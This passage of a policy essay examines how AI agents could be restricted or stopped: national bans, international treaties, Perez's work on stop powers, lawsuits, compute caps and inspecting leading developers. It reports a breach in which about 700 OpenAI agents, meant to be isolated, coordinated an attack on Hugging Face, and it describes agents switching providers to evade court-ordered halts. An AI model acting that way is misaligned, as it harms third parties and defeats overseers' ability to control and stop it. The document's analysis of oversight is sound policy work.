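A government could ban companies from publishing models above some threshold, and could ban domestic businesses from using foreign ones as agents. The second rule would greatly affect companies like Cursor, which built a commercial coding agent on a Chinese model, but would have less effect on criminals or on companies in countries without the rule. Competitive pressure would also make each government reluctant to act alone.

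### Agreement between governments

An international agreement could reduce this problem if governments could check on one another. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares closing data centres to decommissioning nuclear weapons under the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, because neither side would have to trust the other's word. The comparison suits data centres, which are large and use a lot of electricity, but it is a poor fit for an agent's permissions because an operator can change them after the inspectors leave.

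The talks on autonomous weapons are a closer precedent for restricting autonomy itself. Governments have held them in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. In 2019, they agreed on 11 guiding principles, none of them legally binding. In 2023, they asked a group of experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

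Nine years of talks had not settled even the form of an agreement, though autonomous weapons are a much narrower subject than AI agents in general. Agreement is difficult partly because compliance is hard to verify. A drone that needs an operator's permission to fire can look identical to one that does not, and its owner may be able to convert one into the other with a software update. Armies also expect an advantage from weapons that keep working when an enemy jams their communications.

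Nuclear diplomacy gives some reason for patience. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* argues that there were so many nuclear treaties because governments broadly agreed on the goal of preventing nuclear war but struggled to agree on the means. They could deal with testing in one treaty and proliferation in another. But governments do not yet share a comparable goal for AI agents, since many want the economic growth that agents might bring.

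### Who can order a stop

If officials discover a forbidden agent, someone still has to stop it. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that lawmakers need to decide who may stop which system, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. He thinks they wrongly treat the problem as only a matter of installing a button. He starts with an escalator, where the danger is visible and anyone may press the button. In February 2026, a man caught in an escalator near Boston lay there for more than 20 minutes as riders passed before a transit employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

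A chemical plant is hard to stop because operators have to shut it down in the right order, and stopping one train affects others on the railway. With an AI agent, control may also be divided among many companies, and the agent may work around an attempt to halt it.

An AI agent can depend on several companies at once, which makes it hard to stop with a court order, because an order binds particular people or companies. Suppose a trading agent uses one company's model, runs on another company's server and has an account with a broker. If a court orders the first company to cut off access, the agent's software could switch to a different model. If the court orders the broker to freeze the account, the agent stops trading there but may have accounts elsewhere. The judge needs to know about all of these connections, and the person who set up the agent may be the only one who does.

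Perez used two language models from different companies to classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, but mostly technical for physical harms and for agents, so giving a court more power would not have been enough in those cases.

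The 80% figure probably overstates how often attempts to stop AI fail, because an agent stopped before it does harm is less likely to appear in a collection of harmful incidents. Deciding what would have allowed someone to stop an agent also requires judgement about events that never happened. The distinction between legal and technical obstacles is still useful because they need different remedies.

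In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government used export controls, and Perez notes that it never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic restored worldwide access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had worried the government. An official can therefore halt a commercial model within days if one company runs it, though the order may affect far more people than intended.

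The Hugging Face breach in July was harder to handle. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and some 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. A court could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the attack while it was happening, because nobody knew its agents were responsible.

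Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could restart. He proposes a duty to maintain a means of stopping an agent at every point where somebody could halt it, and emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. He would also give regulators and independent evaluators access to the evidence they need, and require safeguards in case a stop fails.

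### Suing before the harm

Some campaigners want courts to intervene much earlier. In November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

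A ruling for the nonprofits would avoid the difficulty of tracking down an agent that is already running. But the judge would have to decide what counts as "most advanced" and when the companies could resume, without the thresholds that the lawyer's blog post recommends. The order would bind only the companies in the case. It would also restrict the development of models that only give advice, unless the judge made an exception.

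Courts can also be slow. Amazon needed four months to get an order against one company's browser on one website, and the order never took effect. A suit over the development of AI would raise harder questions, and the companies would have good reason to appeal.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken a more conventional route by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Bonta claims that OpenAI did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing. The case concerns a specific event, so a court can more easily decide what went wrong, and the company can pay. The suit may make developers more careful, but only after someone has been harmed.

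### Counting computers instead

A regulator can avoid many of these problems by restricting computing power. California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker presented with Bonta on 7 December 2026, would limit the computing power that developers can use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Leading developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety research and advancing their models. Independent evaluators would check the reports, and the governor's emergency services office could limit the deployment of the most advanced models.

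Large training runs are hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ operations would take about 290,000 chips running for 100 days. An inspector could check a company's reports against its chip purchases and electricity bills.

It is harder to check what the chips were used for. If a company uses AI agents to find a faster way of training models, and the method also makes safety experiments cheaper, the company could describe the work as either capabilities or safety research. Evaluators would need access to its experiments and internal records, which the company would understand better than they did. A limit on total computing would be easier to verify than one on self-improvement, but it would also restrict more harmless work.

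Neither limit targets autonomy. A small model that runs a company's bank account without supervision could stay far below the threshold, while a huge model that only answers scientists' questions could exceed it. The limit on self-improvement comes closer, because AI systems that do research on AI often work with little supervision. But a company could comply with it and still sell fully autonomous agents to the public, unless the state used its separate power over deployment.

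### Binding only the largest developers

Supporters of restrictions can reply that officials do not need to catch every agent. The systems Cohen fears most are capable long-term planners, and for now only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models. Officials could inspect those companies closely and leave private users and small businesses to ordinary law. The Hugging Face breach supports this view, since the agents belonged to one of the companies that such a rule would cover.

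The largest developers may also accept some supervision. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies and coordinating checkpoints for new capabilities. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Their support makes inspection easier to arrange, but it does not oblige them to stop when an evaluator objects.

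The rule would have to cover the leading Chinese developers, or they could overtake the companies it restrained. That would still require an international agreement, but mainly between two governments, which would be much easier than reaching consensus in Geneva. Each government could focus its monitoring on a limited number of large data centres in the other's territory.

The number of developers to inspect would grow as training required less computing. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a system that took 290,000 chips to train would need about 9,000 after five years. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to inspect many more companies, including some that had nothing to do with dangerous agents. A rule for the largest developers could therefore delay the most dangerous systems for some years, and its value would depend on whether researchers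 used that time to find a reliable way to control them.
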